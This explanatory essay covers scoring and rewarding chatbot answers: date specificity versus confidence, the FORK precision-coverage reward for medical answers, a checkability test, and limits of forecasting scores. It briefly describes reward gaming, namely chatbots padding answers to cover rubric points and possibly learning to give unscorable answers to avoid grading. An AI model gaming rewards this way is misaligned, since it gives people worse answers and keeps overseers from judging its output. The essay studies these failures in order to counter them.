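The model does best by giving the year. If only accuracy counted, naming the century would score higher than naming the year, and saying "in the past thousand years" would score higher still. Under this score, the emptiest answer earns no more than saying "I don't know." The model should give the full date only if it is more than about 69% sure of it.

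The less specific an answer is, the surer the model has to be before giving it. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* is above 1/(1 + *G*), which is 50% for an answer that names a day, 65% for a year and 85% for a century. That seems right, since a wrong century is penalized as much as a wrong day, but a right century earns far less than a right day.

To teach this behaviour, Ellinger and Groh asked each of four small or medium-sized models the same question 20 times and found the most detailed answer that at least 16 replies supported. They trained each model to give that answer, or to say "I don't know" if the replies had too little in common.

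On dates of birth and death, all four models' scores rose. The researchers also compared training with a cruder fix, which cut every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year. They chose that level afterwards to give the best result on the test. For Ministral 3 3B, cutting every date to the year nearly doubled its accuracy, from 38% to 75%, so many of its wrong dates had contained the right year. The trained model was right less often, 70% of the time, but scored 0.30 compared with 0.15 because it kept details when its confidence was high. Training also scored higher than the cruder fix for Qwen3.5-9B, though that difference could be due to chance, and the two tied for the smallest model.

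The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, was the exception. Training raised its score on dates from −0.03 to 0.16, but shortening every date to just the year would have raised it to 0.30. Its score on places fell slightly.

In another test, they asked models who wrote a book or owned a company, and compared the answers with a stock reply such as "It was written by an author." Their rule preferred any correct answer to a wrong one or an abstention, and the more detailed of two correct answers. The stock reply won more often than it lost against every model, both before and after training, because it was never wrong. All four models beat it more often after training, with the smallest model rising from 7% to 33% of the time.

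The birth-date score also has gaps. It treats a one-day error the same as a five-century error. It can't give credit for "either York or Bath", although that answer narrows the possibilities a lot. And it counts every day in the 1,000 years as equally likely, so "the nineteenth century" earns the same score whether the question is about Einstein or about someone the user already knew was a Victorian.

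### Long answers

A long answer to an open question, such as a request for medical advice, makes many claims, and no answer key lists the right ones. Developers often use a rubric instead, a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. A language model checks which points the answer covers, and the chatbot's reward is the share it covers. This can encourage a different kind of empty answer, because a chatbot that says everything will cover most of the list.

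*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy called FORK. It splits the answer into sentences and measures precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, FORK gives each point on the checklist one credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address that point. If four sentences all tell the patient to drink water, each gets a quarter of a credit. A language model then sets how much credit a sentence needs to count as necessary.

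The reward combines coverage *C* and precision *P* in a harmonic mean, 2*CP*/(*C* + *P*), which is low if either one is low. A padded answer with 80% coverage and 25% precision gets 0.38, and a tighter one with 60% coverage and 70% precision gets 0.65. A single sentence with perfect precision that covers 5% of the list gets about 0.10. An ordinary average would give that sentence 0.53, which would again reward chatbots for raising their precision by saying very little.

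Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with several rewards. GPT-5.4 graded the results.

| Reward | Points covered | Sentences correct and necessary | Length compared with original | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23% | 47% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage | 36% | 26% | 3.8 | 3% |
| Coverage, with "be necessary" and "be correct" added to the checklist | 38% | 28% | 3.5 | 4% |
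| FORK | 33% | 53% | 1.5 | 68% |

Rewarding coverage alone made the answers nearly four times as long and almost always worse than the ones the model gave before training. Adding two general instructions to the checklist barely helped, probably because they were two items among many. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage.

Language models made all of these judgments, and they had trouble judging necessity. The grader that Ryu and colleagues used in training had a correlation of 0.53 with the majority view of three leading models on which sentences were necessary, compared with 0.70 on which were correct. FORK also can't recognise a useful point that the checklist left out, and it doesn't reliably catch vagueness. For example, "see a doctor if you are worried" could pass as correct and necessary if the checklist item is "explains when to seek help", but it should fail if the item is "advises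 urgent care for a stiff neck with fever".

### A checkability test

Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a checkable claim before any of these scores can work. For most answers, it is enough to ask what the claim is, by when someone can check it, and what evidence will settle it.

| Answer | What claim? | By when? | Judged by what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A great empire will fall." | The fall of an unnamed empire | No date | Nothing agreed |
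| "The harvest will be poor." | No cut-off for "poor" | This harvest | Nothing agreed |
| "Exercise supports health." | No effect or amount | No period | Nothing agreed |
| "You will get a job offer by 7 April." | A job offer | 7 April | The offer itself |
| "There is a 70% chance that this harvest will bring in less than half the usual grain." | A stated shortfall, with a probability | When the grain is in | The scales |

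For a fact about the past, such as a birth date, the answer to "by when?" is usually "now".

When the criteria are set and who applies them matter as much as how the prediction is worded. The prediction of an earthquake on 18 June 1974 would pass a test for a clear claim and a date, but the followers who stayed decided afterwards that it had come true. Agreeing beforehand on what would count, and having someone outside the group judge the result, would have ruled that out. Prediction markets need such agreements because people bet money on the result, which is why Li and colleagues chose their questions from one.

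An answer can pass the test and still be worthless. "The sun will rise tomorrow" has a claim, a date and very good evidence. So a grader uses the test only to determine whether an answer can be scored, then scores it by comparing it with a baseline.

A user can apply the test by asking a chatbot to restate its answer as a claim with a date, a probability and a way to check it. If the chatbot can't, the answer contained no prediction, although it may still have contained something else of value.

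### What such scores miss

That last possibility is the most serious objection to scoring answers this way. Nobody can look up whether you were wrong to cancel on a friend, and a developer who rewarded only checkable claims might get a chatbot that responds to grief with forecasts. Some of these questions contain a factual part that a grader can score separately, such as whether people usually resent a late cancellation. The rest needs a different kind of judgment, and a grader should leave it unscored instead of giving it a zero. A chatbot could then learn to favor answers that can't be scored, as an oracle does when it mostly approves altars. Graders could watch for this by checking how often the chatbot gives an unscorable answer to a question that had a scorable one.

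People also worry that scoring will punish honest uncertainty, and raw Brier scores can seem to do so. An honest 50% on a coin toss scores 0.25, while an honest 99% on an easy question scores about 0.01 on average, so a forecaster who picks easy questions will look very skilled. Comparing forecasters on the same questions, or with a baseline for each question, fixes this. Nobody can beat 50% on a fair coin, so the honest forecaster loses nothing by the comparison. Abstaining needs similar protection, so Ellinger and Groh score it above an error, as Kalai and colleagues do with their stated penalties.

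A model can easily fake precision, but doing so gains it very little under a proper score. Saying "63.7%" when the evidence supports only "about 60%" sounds more expert but changes the expected penalty by only 0.037², or roughly 0.001. False precision can still mislead users, because people tend to trust calibrated-looking numbers more than they should, especially in finance and policy, as Li and colleagues warn. If a chatbot has no published record, a percentage from it deserves about as much trust as the word "probably".

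The hardest practical problem is delay. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new system on its main table, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of its questions have resolved, mostly short-range ones. A good record of forecasting next month's share prices is weak evidence that a system can predict what a country will look like in 2045.

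Developers can't wait that long to train a model. They can use old questions whose answers are already known, but the model may have memorized those answers from its training data. Claude Opus had a resolution of 0.048 on events before the end of 2024 and 0.034 on later ones, and memorization is one plausible reason for the difference.

A grader can catch some errors on the day a model answers, even if the event is twenty years away. Yang and colleagues describe a model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. The two forecasts can't both be right. Whichever party wins, their squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while saying 50% for each would have given 0.50. But consistency is a low standard, because when there are only two possible outcomes, a fence-sitter can always meet it by giving each of them 50%.
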